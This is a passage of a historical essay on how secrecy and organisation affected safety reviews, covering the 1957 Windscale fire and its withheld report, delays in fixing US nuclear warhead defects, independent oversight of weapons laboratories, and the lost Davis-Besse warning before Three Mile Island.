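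Cockcroft's trip is evidence that American advice could influence British safety despite the ban, though it does not show what he learned about stored energy. The ban probably helps explain why the piles lacked suitable instruments when they started up in 1950 and 1951. It explains the fire much less well, because by October 1957 the staff had already done seven Wigner releases. They knew the graphite stored energy and the releases were tricky, and they did not need American permission to install more thermometers.

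The historian Lorna Arnold's *Windscale 1957*, the standard account, puts more weight on production demands. The government wanted tritium for a British hydrogen bomb as fast as possible, and the piles had to make it as well as plutonium. Arnold also found that the designers had not known about Wigner energy, so the two explanations are compatible. The designers unknowingly built a pile that was hard to heat safely, and the government kept it running to meet military demand.

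### The heating of October 1957

Operators shut down Pile No. 1 on 7 October and began the eighth release. By the next morning, it seemed from the instrument readings that the release was dying out, so they heated the pile a second time, although parts of the graphite were still getting hotter.

Engineers had positioned the pile's thermocouples, its electrical thermometers, to measure the hottest spots in normal operation. During a release, the hottest spots were elsewhere, so the readings misled the operators. The inquiry placed the start of the fire just below the middle of the pile and towards the front.

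Another instrument, the scanning gear, was meant to detect burst cans by testing the air leaving the channels. Stonehaven, who had read the government's account closely, pointed out that this could not work during a release, when there was no airflow. When the staff tried to use the gear after the release, it jammed. David Mosey, an industry safety specialist quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, found that the operators' only formal written instructions were in a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

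According to the inquiry, the second heating most likely burst one or more fuel cans. The exposed uranium then reacted with air and gave off more heat, and further Wigner releases added to that heat. The inquiry could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge, which the pile used to make tritium, had failed first. Arnold considered the question still open.

On 10 October staff looked into the pile and saw it glowing. At 6:46 p.m. the glow was obvious at the rear face, and by 8:30 the flames were blue. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, estimated that about 120 channels were burning. Workers tried to push the distorted slugs out with steel rods. Carbon dioxide had little effect, as at Rocky Flats a month earlier, and the managers considered using water.

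Water could have reacted with the hot metal or graphite to make a gas that exploded and blew out the filters, and it might have restarted the chain reaction. But the managers had heard that much above 1,200°C the graphite might release another store of Wigner energy and ignite the whole pile. On the morning of 11 October, Tuohy had hoses positioned two feet above the fire. The water had no effect at first. The fans had kept the firefighters cool but also fed the flames, and when Tuohy switched them off, the fire died down.

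### Iodine, milk and polonium

The filters trapped some of the radioactive dust, but gases could pass through. The main danger to the public was iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in young children. The authorities banned milk from 17 farms, then extended the ban to about 200 square miles. They lifted the last restrictions within about six weeks. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, so less than 3 percent was left by then. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they had poured away.

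Frank Anderson, a local member of Parliament, asked why people had heard nothing for almost 24 hours. According to Hansard, Macmillan replied that radioactivity in the air and on the ground had never approached a dangerous level. His reply did not address the concern about milk, which could be dangerous to a child even when the air was safe to breathe.

The first estimates put the iodine release at about 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies). In 2007 John Garland and Richard Wakeford used weather records and contamination measurements to reach a central estimate of about 1,800 terabecquerels, with a plausible range of 900 to 3,700. Even 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 weighs less than half a gram.

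The public learned even later that the fire had released polonium-210, which the piles made by irradiating bismuth. It was used in the neutron source that set off early atomic bombs and, like plutonium, is harmful mainly inside the body. In 1983 the researcher John Urquhart pointed out in New Scientist that the National Radiological Protection Board had left the polonium out of its new assessment of deaths from the fire. The board then added about 8.8 terabecquerels and raised its estimate of fatal cancers from about 20 to just over 30. Garland and Wakeford later estimated the polonium release at 42 terabecquerels (about a quarter of a gram), with a possible range of 14 to 110 terabecquerels.

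A common estimate now is that the fire will have caused about 100 cancer deaths. This estimate comes from multiplying small doses by large populations, and epidemiological studies suggest the true number is lower. Whatever the total, nobody in 1957 could have judged the government's assurances about health without knowing about the polonium.

### What Penney found and what the public read

Sir William Penney, the physicist who led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry. His committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the abstract of the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*.

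The committee was not very independent. Penney belonged to the Authority's board and needed Windscale's plutonium for his weapons. The National Archives lists the other members as Harwell's deputy director and two engineering professors. Both professors were on the Authority's panel of consultants, and the Authority's secretary also served as secretary to the inquiry. According to Hansard, Labour members of Parliament asked for someone less involved, and Macmillan answered that none of the committee came from the industrial group that ran Windscale. Ten days later he told the House that one difficulty was that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

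Yet Penney's report concluded that the second heating had come "too soon and too rapidly", and it strongly criticised the Authority's equipment and organisation. The Authority had not clearly divided responsibility for safety among its safety, medical and radiation officers. But the report praised the staff's response to the fire as prompt and efficient. Macmillan called the report scrupulously honest, even ruthless. The members found these faults despite their ties to the Authority, but they had no say in who could read the report.

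On 8 November the government instead published a white paper, the Atomic Energy Office's *Accident at Windscale No.1 Pile on 10th October, 1957* (1957). It contained a less technical account by Penney's committee, the committee's findings on protecting workers and the public, and comments by the Medical Research Council. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it summarised the findings faithfully. It disclosed the poor instruments and the jammed scanning gear. But the full report, with its hour-by-hour account of the flames and the risks of using water, showed much more vividly how dangerous the fire had been.

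The two documents differed more in how they treated the people involved. In his introduction, Macmillan blamed the accident partly on inadequate instruments and partly on "faults of judgment by the operating staff", which he attributed to weak organisation. This was a defensible summary of Penney's findings, but readers could not see the evidence about the organisation and naturally looked for someone to blame. The Press' *Accident at Windscale* (1957) reported that the staff's union accused the government of blaming a scientist who had not been present when the decision was made. The union also said the main cause was still unknown, which was partly true.

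Arnold thought the accident had become inevitable and that the operators had behaved with outstanding courage. She may be too generous in calling it inevitable, since a longer wait before the second heating might have prevented this particular fire. Macmillan also told the House that the accident had happened during "a routine maintenance operation". This was misleading, because the staff had done the operation only seven times before, with instruments designed for something else.

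### Why Macmillan withheld the report

The white paper told the public that publishing the report would not be in the national interest, because the report described the design and operation of a defence installation and assumed a good deal of technical knowledge.

On 6 November, Macmillan gave his ministers more grounds for withholding the report. According to the Cabinet Secretary's notebook, held by The National Archives, he said the report was very technical and revealed how a defence plant worked, and that publication was "specially inopportune now in light of Anglo-U.S. discussions" on atomic energy.

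Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to support closer scientific cooperation after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Andrew Brown recounts that Macmillan called a full exchange of nuclear technology "the great prize". He summarized the talks for the Cabinet on 28 October, the day the Authority received Penney's report. The report reached Macmillan the next morning.

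The British government passed information from the inquiry to an American atomic energy team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. It probably withheld the inquiry from the public because of Congress, which had to amend the Atomic Energy Act before the United States could share the weapons knowledge Britain wanted. A published account of a badly run British plant could have helped opponents of the amendments, whatever American specialists had learned in private. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the two governments still discussing the amendments at a later meeting between Eisenhower and Macmillan.

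Macmillan also feared for public confidence at home. The sources disagree about who encouraged him. The Los Angeles Times reports that he ordered a rewrite after members of the Authority expressed concern about the findings, and that officials tried to recover every copy of the original. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Authority wanted to publish the report in full. Its members may have disagreed, or wanted publication while worrying about its effects. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio report, mentions warnings about confidence in the industry and comments from a Ministry of Defence official, so the pressure may have come from several directions.

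Secrecy at Mayak and Rocky Flats mostly kept a state's knowledge from its enemies or spared its managers embarrassment. At Windscale, a democratic government hid part of what it knew about a dangerous plant to protect its access to American secrets. The American ban encouraged this concealment, even though it did not directly cause the fire. The concealment worked, or at least did not harm the negotiations, since the two countries signed their Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958.

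The Authority and the government made changes after the fire even though the report was withheld. The Authority never restarted either pile. Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist, led three further committees on the technical lessons and on the Authority's organisation. In 1960 the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a regulator outside the Authority. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles at the time of the fire, joined it and later became its chief inspector.

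But secrecy did keep the report from at least one person with a strong claim to read it. Hinton had overseen the building of the piles, then left the Authority to run the electricity industry, which was building civil reactors that also used graphite. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government would not give him the full report. The white paper assured the public that these reactors could not have the same accident. There was a sound argument for this, because they were cooled by carbon dioxide instead of air. Hinton still had to rely on the government's summary, although he would have understood the original.

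The papers became public in January 1988 under the rule that opened most government records after thirty years. Arnold, by then the Authority's official historian, had persuaded the government to release them together. Officials kept back a limited number, but Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, said that none of those dealt with the causes or consequences of the fire (Hansard, 1988). He added that everything in the newly released papers was already public for those who cared to look. That was largely true of the cause, which the white paper had explained. But the white paper had not disclosed in 1957 that the negotiations with Washington were one reason voters could not read the report.

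## American warheads: defects found by reviewers inside the secret

By March 1958, President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had spoken optimistically to British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan about the safety of American bombs. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Security Archive commentary on declassified documents, reports that neither man knew the United States was introducing a new kind of weapon with new risks. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, soon pointed out that their statements did not cover the new weapon.

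Strauss could correct the president because he was inside the program, and insiders also found most of the other known defects in American warheads. They had the clearances and the data, and some of them had the job of looking for problems. Getting the defects repaired took them much longer than finding them.

### Weapons with the core sealed inside

Crews kept the nuclear core of earlier bombs apart from the conventional explosive until they armed the weapon, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. The new "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in and were always ready for use. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and in August 1958 a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability approached zero.

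Sandia, in New Mexico, was the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads. In a secret 1959 study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, its engineers put the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. But they also wrote that as long as the weapons had to be ready for use, safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

Carlson had to collect his accident data from reluctant armed services, and he recommended a channel for the Defense Department to report every accident to the Commission. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who later campaigned for safer weapons, recalled that he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports. Compartmentation did direct harm here by keeping designers from learning how their weapons behaved in crashes and fires. The services may also have withheld the reports out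 of pride, but the designers could not easily get them elsewhere.

### One-point safety and the one-in-a-million rule

A nuclear weapon works only if the explosive around its core goes off in a precisely coordinated way. An accident would normally set it off at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such a detonation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Even in a one-point safe weapon, the conventional explosion can scatter plutonium over a wide area.

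Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set this limit in 1968. The text is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell. Walske also required that the chance of a faulty warhead going off by itself be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in each accident.

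Earlier requirements had also included a figure of one in a million, but it was unclear whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, calculated that if it applied to each weapon, 10,000 weapons would pose a risk to the country of about one in a hundred. Under Walske's limit for normal conditions, the same 10,000 weapons would have a combined risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in a million per year if they served for ten years.

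Experience cannot confirm such small probabilities. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of American weapons accidents, counted 23 weapons that had been in fires without detonating. If the chance of a detonation in each fire were *p*, the chance of no detonations in 23 fires would be (1 − *p*)²³. This is still 5 percent when *p* is 12 percent, so the record rules out only risks above roughly one in eight. Ruling out a risk of one in a million in the same way would take about 3 million fires.

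Engineers therefore had to design weapons that would fail safely in accidents nobody had foreseen. In 1972 Sandia developed a system that isolates the critical electrical parts from stray current. Two independent barriers stay closed unless they receive signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. In a fire, another part needed for detonation fails before the barriers do, which leaves the weapon a dud. The Drell panel reported that each barrier should fail less than once in a thousand accidents, which implies that both would fail less than once in a million. That figure holds only if one accident cannot defeat both barriers together, so the part that fails early matters as much as the barriers.

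### Goldsboro and the memo of 1969

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, some 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out safety pins that were supposed to stay in place until the crew deliberately released the bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. A switch left on "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell freely and was not as close to detonating, but the impact damaged its switch and turned it to "armed".

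Sandia's engineers examined the parts and reported in February. They were worried about the cords that had pulled out the pins. A program to remove these cords had already begun, and the engineers recommended extending it quickly to all such bombs on airborne alert.

Eight years later Parker F. Jones, the supervisor of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reviewed the accident in a memo called "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to KVPR (2013), a Californian radio station, he wrote that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Jones was right that one switch was too little protection. The National Security Archive points out that this switch worked as its designers intended, but the same kind had failed in other incidents, and in 1958 the Joint Chiefs had counted on four separate controls.

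The public knew the bombs had fallen, but not how close Sandia's engineers thought one had come to exploding. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) recounts that Schlosser found the memo while researching his book and that The Guardian published it in September 2013. By then the memo was 44 years old, and the bombs had long since left service.

The stricter limits of 1968 came after two accidents that the government could not hide. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but in both, conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium. The United States stopped keeping bombers on airborne alert in 1968, and the Drell panel found that no accident since then had dispersed plutonium from a weapon.

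### Sixteen years of briefings

Stevens's department burned and crushed weapon parts to find out how they behaved in accidents. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided the older weapons needed the new electrical protection. Some Sandia managers opposed this. Stevens recalled them arguing in February 1974 that a retrofit would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that research needed the money.

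Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that year that the services should retrofit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which obtained Stevens's internal history of the subject, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's engineers began showing officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. Some officials, including Donald Cotter, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, reacted angrily because they saw the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. The engineers had once tactlessly called some safety devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers had replied bluntly that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel.

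A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict when a weapon might detonate in certain accidents, or even show how unsafe it was. Senior officials reasoned that because no accidental nuclear detonation had ever occurred, they could do more studies and wait for better weapons. The 23 fires show how weak that argument was. The officials had a better reason to be cautious about retrofits, because in the 1960s a safety mechanism had made one type of submarine warhead so unreliable that the Navy had to replace every one.

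Sandia's engineers identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some improvements, but the same four weapons were still a concern when another Sandia engineer, R. N. Brodie, wrote a secret history of the program in the mid-1980s. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark found it "distressing" that the government had identified the technical means for safer weapons in 1973 but had begun modifying weapons only in 1984. In 1988 an Energy Department panel under Gordon Moe concluded that attention to safety had waned.

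The engineers worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert at American bases. Since 1974 specialists had warned that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. Senior officials in both departments avoided questions about it.

In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the Secretary of Energy. The Washington Post revealed the problem in 1990. That May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers, and by the end of the year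 he had permanently banned loading it on them in peacetime.

According to a tribute to Peurifoy published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), over 5,000 people were briefed, and there were two high-level scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé, before the last weapons he considered unsafe were gone. The tribute describes a twelve-year effort, but sixteen years passed between Fowler's letter and Cheney's order.

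### The Drell panel

In June 1990, members of the House Armed Services Committee asked Drell to review the safety of certain warheads, and the Senate's committee joined the request. Drell worked with Charles Townes, another physicist, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. All three had long advised the government or worked for it, so they belonged to the weapons establishment. But they reported to Congress, not to the officials who ran the program.

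The Secretary of Energy promised his department's full cooperation. The panel received formal briefings and visited a bomber base and a Trident submarine base, though it had no time to see Army weapons in the field. It reported in December and put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section. Even so, the public part names several weapons:

| Weapon | The panel's concern | Action by December 1990 |
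|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A missile | It lacked the new electrical protection and stood on alert near runways. | Cheney had taken it off alert, but the Air Force kept it in reserve. |
| Nuclear artillery shells | The public report mentions only a serious safety concern. | The government was already modifying them. |
| Trident II submarine missile with the W88 warhead | An accident while loading the missile might detonate its propellant and then the warheads' explosive. | The panel asked for an immediate policy review. |

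In 1983 the Navy had to choose between safety and range for its missile. Ordinary high explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the "insensitive" kind needs an impact of well over 1,000. The insensitive kind also has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller yields, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The planners judged the safety advantage insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places.

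By 1990 the panel was less sure of that judgment. If the explosive in one warhead detonated, plutonium could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres, and the cleanup could cost at least half a billion dollars. A fire without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometre. The Navy could have avoided the loading problem by attaching the warheads after the missile was in the submarine, but this was not its standard procedure.

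Better computers had also changed the assessment. Designers had modelled explosions in two dimensions for years, although a real accident can strike a weapon from any direction. Supercomputers had become over a hundred times more capable, and in the three years before the report designers had begun making realistic three-dimensional calculations. They found that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed. As with the RBMK, analysts discovered a danger when their tools improved. Publishing the older calculations might have prompted a warning, but few outsiders had the computers or weapons data to improve on them.

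The panel was troubled that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade remained unattended". By the start of 1990, only 52 percent of the stockpile had the new electrical protection, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. Many older weapons still did not meet the limits that Walske had set 22 years earlier. The government had put new weapons ahead of repairs and expected to retire the old ones soon.

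The panel also explained why the existing reviewers had not forced a decision. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the two groups that examined its safety, and most of their members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. On another committee, a one-star admiral had to chair discussions that included higher-ranking officers. The Energy Department's weapons office had gone more than three years without a permanent head.

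The panel recommended "red teams" to search for faults in each weapon and its handling. These teams would include no one from the weapon's development team and could take unresolved disagreements as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted those who claimed a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

Supporters of nuclear testing had another reason to stress the defects, because they argued that safety improvements required more tests. A congressman asked the weapons physicist Ray Kidder whether this was true. Kidder's 1990 reply, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record perfect. He was right that no accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but that record, like the 23 fires, could not show that the risk was small.

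Before the panel reported, Cheney had taken the SRAM-A off alert and work on the artillery shells had begun, so the panel can take only part of the credit for what followed. Many other weapons left the stockpile as the Cold War ended. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, concluded in 1995 that the panel's concerns had been mostly resolved, largely by retiring weapons.

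### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts of warheads. The government set up Livermore in California in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). During the Cold War, designers relied mainly on test explosions to show whether a design worked, and the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally. They have relied on each other's reviews much more since the United States stopped testing in 1992.

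The most direct form of mutual review began in 2008. Each laboratory's director chooses questions about the safety, reliability or effectiveness of the weapons that laboratory is responsible for, and a team at the other laboratory studies those questions using its own methods and computer models. The two teams share their approaches and results, so the reviewers also see how the designers reached their answers.

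When the teams get different results, they try to find out why. For years, Los Alamos and Livermore modelled plutonium under extreme conditions differently, and comparing both approaches in detail with the data settled some long-standing disagreements. The reviewers report directly to the director who asked for the review. He also hears from his own design team and uses both accounts in his annual assessment letter on the stockpile. Disagreements therefore reach him without passing through the designers, but he has considerable influence over how they appear in the letter.

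Defects can also come to light through red teams, which Congress made part of the annual assessment in 2003, thirteen years after the Drell panel proposed something similar. Their members come from all three laboratories and report to the director of the laboratory under review. Retired weapons designers and officers also carry out a yearly review for the military command in charge of the weapons.

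The National Academies committee concluded that these reviews were healthy and robust. Each laboratory took part in about 800 a year, and about half included someone from outside. In the committee's best example, Sandia's own reviewers had missed a mathematical error in the safety design of an arming system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both laboratories adopted it.

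These examples suggest that newcomers with access find defects better than experienced colleagues do, and a secret program can bring in newcomers by clearing them. But the laboratories chose the examples and may have picked ones that ended well. They also described cases in which reviewers recommended a remedy and the Air Force or Navy did not adopt it, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In one case, the review was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to spend the money.

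The committee also found weaknesses. Los Alamos and Livermore had little written guidance on when to hold a review or what to do with its findings, and Sandia rarely invited outside experts to review its components. Some observers worried that the two design laboratories were becoming too alike, as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer codes. Two teams that use the same code can make the same mistake and take their agreement as evidence that they are right. The National Academies therefore urged the laboratories to keep independent design teams with different methods.

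Rivalry can also spoil a review. In a competition to design a replacement warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting of colleagues, managers and government officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it caused resentment and distrust that persisted when the committee reported in 2015. The 2008 arrangement avoids this by giving the results only to the director and keeping them out of funding decisions. AI developers who test each other's models face a similar conflict between candour and competition.

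### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on health and safety at the nation's nuclear weapons facilities. For example, the Board's staff monitor work with nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, according to HSToday. The Board is independent of the Department of Energy and has a legal right of ready access to the department's facilities, but it cannot order repairs. It exerts influence mainly through formal recommendations, to which the Secretary must reply publicly, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

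In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board, without consulting the Board or the public, as the Energy Communities Alliance's *Everything That's Happened with DOE Order 140.1 So Far* (2018) complained. The 2001 rules had given the Board access to whatever facilities, staff and information it considered necessary. According to the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018), the new order restricted information about less hazardous facilities and counted only people outside a site's boundary as the public, which excluded the workers closest to any accident.

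In a letter to the Secretary that September, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) objected that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" its ability to do its legal duty. Its staff estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29 percent of the facilities. That estimate was a worst case from people whose jobs were at stake, but they did lose some access. According to Leone's *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (2019), a Board member said in April 2019 that the department had twice in a row kept staff out of certain meetings at one site.

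The department replaced the order in June 2020. That October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the 2018 order was inconsistent with the law. It also found that the new order left some concerns about access unresolved, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020).

The department restricted the Board's oversight of workers and less hazardous facilities without relying on classification. It could limit an independent reviewer by redefining what the reviewer needed to see. But the Board could still hold a public hearing, publish its complaint and appeal to Congress. Stevens and Peurifoy, by contrast, had worked inside a laboratory that depended on the department for funding, and could not lawfully have published the details of the defects.

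### Quick repairs and slow ones

The warhead program did repair some defects promptly or thoroughly. Safety reviewers found that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to launch a Polaris A-3 submarine missile without authority. The Navy proposed a remedy, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it inadequate. Walske agreed, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. Shay got a pay rise. The Drell panel also called the rapid modification of the artillery shells exemplary.

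Shay had the support of a senior Pentagon official, while senior officials opposed Fowler and Peurifoy for years. The retrofits Fowler and Peurifoy wanted also covered many weapons and competed with new weapons for money. Thousands of people with clearances heard their case, so secrecy did not keep the danger from those who could have dealt with it. Budgets, conflicts of interest and fifteen more years without an accidental nuclear explosion explain most of the delay.

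But classification probably made it easier to resist them. People who lived near the bomber bases did not know enough to object, and officials could put off the laboratories without defending themselves in public. After years of secret briefings, the government removed the SRAM-A from alert within weeks of the Senate hearing. The end of the Cold War had made alert bombers less important, and Glenn was asking questions before the press reports, so publicity was not the only cause. The Drell panel noted, however, that the removal followed public disclosure.

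Classification also made it harder for weapons specialists to learn from this history. Stevens wanted his account to reach as many of them as possible and planned to give it the lowest restriction, but Sandia gave it a higher one because it was so detailed. He then wrote a shorter version, which the Energy Department classified as secret.

Outsiders can judge the program only from the cases that the government has declassified, usually with parts removed. These cases may make the program look worse than it was, because defects that engineers quietly repaired can remain secret, or better than it was, if the worst defects are still classified. Even the available documents can be hard to interpret. When the National Security Archive published Sandia's 1961 report on Goldsboro, its editor at first misidentified which bomb had come closer to exploding, and corrected the mistake two days later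 after hearing from Schlosser. A fuller version of the report came out only in 2021. The Archive requested Stevens's history in March 2014, but the copy it published in November 2022 was still missing much of the section on Goldsboro.

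## Three Mile Island: a warning lost without state secrecy

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and the core was badly damaged. Eighteen months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio station with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made the same mistake. Engineers at the manufacturer, the regulator and another utility saw the danger in the meantime, and no secrecy law kept them from warning Three Mile Island.

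The main source is *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College. Its twelve members included a state governor, a union leader and a resident of Middletown, near the plant. Most came from outside the nuclear industry, which made them far more independent than Penney's committee at Windscale.

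### Why the water level rose as the reactor lost water

Both stations had pressurized-water reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). In this type of reactor, pumps send water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water passes through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with a cushion of steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

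Operators had no gauge for the water around the fuel, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. That level falls if a pipe leaks elsewhere. But when the relief valve at the top of the pressurizer sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure drops throughout the system. Hot water near the core begins to boil, and the steam bubbles push other water up into the pressurizer, so its level rises even though the reactor is losing water.

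Operators had learned to worry about a high water level in the pressurizer. A pressurizer completely full of water has no steam cushion, so a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure. Operators called filling it completely "going solid" and turned down the pumps to avoid it.

### The Davis-Besse event of September 1977

On the evening of 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse's reactor was about six months old and running at 9 percent power. A false signal in a safety system interrupted the water supply to a steam generator. Less heat could leave the reactor, so its cooling water warmed and expanded. At a pressure of 2,255 pounds per square inch, the relief valve received a signal to open. According to a timeline in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records, it received nine more signals to open or close in the next 40 seconds, and then it stuck open. A later NRC data sheet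 gives the cause as a missing relay in the valve's control circuit.

An operator shut down the reactor by hand when the water level in the pressurizer reached 290 inches. About 70 seconds later, the pressure had fallen to 1,600 pounds per square inch, which automatically started the high-pressure emergency pumps. The same system cut off cooling to the tank that collected the escaping steam, and the tank's safety disc burst. The operators cut back the emergency pumps while the pressure was falling and the water level was rising.

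After about 20 minutes the operators realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line. By then the pressure had dropped to 875 pounds per square inch, according to an NRC notice. Water boils at about 277°C at that pressure, compared with about 345°C at the pressure where the event began.

The low power level gave the operators time, because fission products give off less heat after a shutdown if the reactor was running at lower power beforehand. A reactor of this size produces about 2,700 megawatts of heat at full power. Twenty minutes after a shutdown from full power, the fuel still gives off about 2 percent of that, or 54 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly two tonnes of water a minute. After running at 9 percent power, the fuel gives off only about 5 megawatts, enough to boil away a fifth of a tonne a minute. The fuel at Davis-Besse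 was also fairly new and had accumulated few long-lived fission products, so it probably gave off less heat than that.

### What happened to the warnings

In an early account of the event for the NRC, station superintendent Jack Evans wrote that the emergency pumps were kept running to help restore the pressure and water level. The Kemeny Commission later concluded that the operators had improperly interfered with the pumps. Evans may have been describing only the end of the event, but a reader of his account would not have learned about the mistake. The NRC's notice listed the event under "Valve Malfunctions", which was accurate but directed attention to the valve rather than the operators' response.

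Several specialists nevertheless understood what had happened:

| Date | Who raised the concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. | The NRC did not notify the utilities. |
| February 1978 | A senior B&W engineer urged that operators receive clear instructions. | B&W issued no new instructions. |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent B&W an analysis of rising level with falling pressure. | B&W took nine months to reply and never told its customers. |

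The B&W engineer wrote in a memorandum to colleagues that at full power the same event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel. In the Kemeny Commission's view, his warning could have prevented the accident if B&W had heeded it. But other B&W managers worried that operators who left the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely. They asked the company's engineers to settle the matter, and for months nobody did.

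B&W may also have had a commercial reason to keep quiet, since manufacturers do not like to advertise faults in their products. Relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident, and it did not tell its customers about the failures or emphasise them in its training. But the Kemeny Commission described the problem as a failure to communicate and did not accuse B&W of concealment. The memorandum's history fits that description, since B&W's managers had not agreed on what to tell customers.

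NRC inspectors sometimes struggled to get their superiors to focus on serious safety issues. James Creswell, an inspector who had pursued the problems at Davis-Besse for more than a year, finally took them to two of the agency's five commissioners in the week before the accident. The NRC collected a lot of information on how plants were running, but had no systematic way to search it for patterns. It could also label a problem "generic", meaning it affected several plants. A utility did not have to solve a generic problem before getting its licence, and the label gave the NRC a convenient way to postpone a decision.

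People raised safety questions and sometimes studied them in depth, but nobody had to resolve them. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure".

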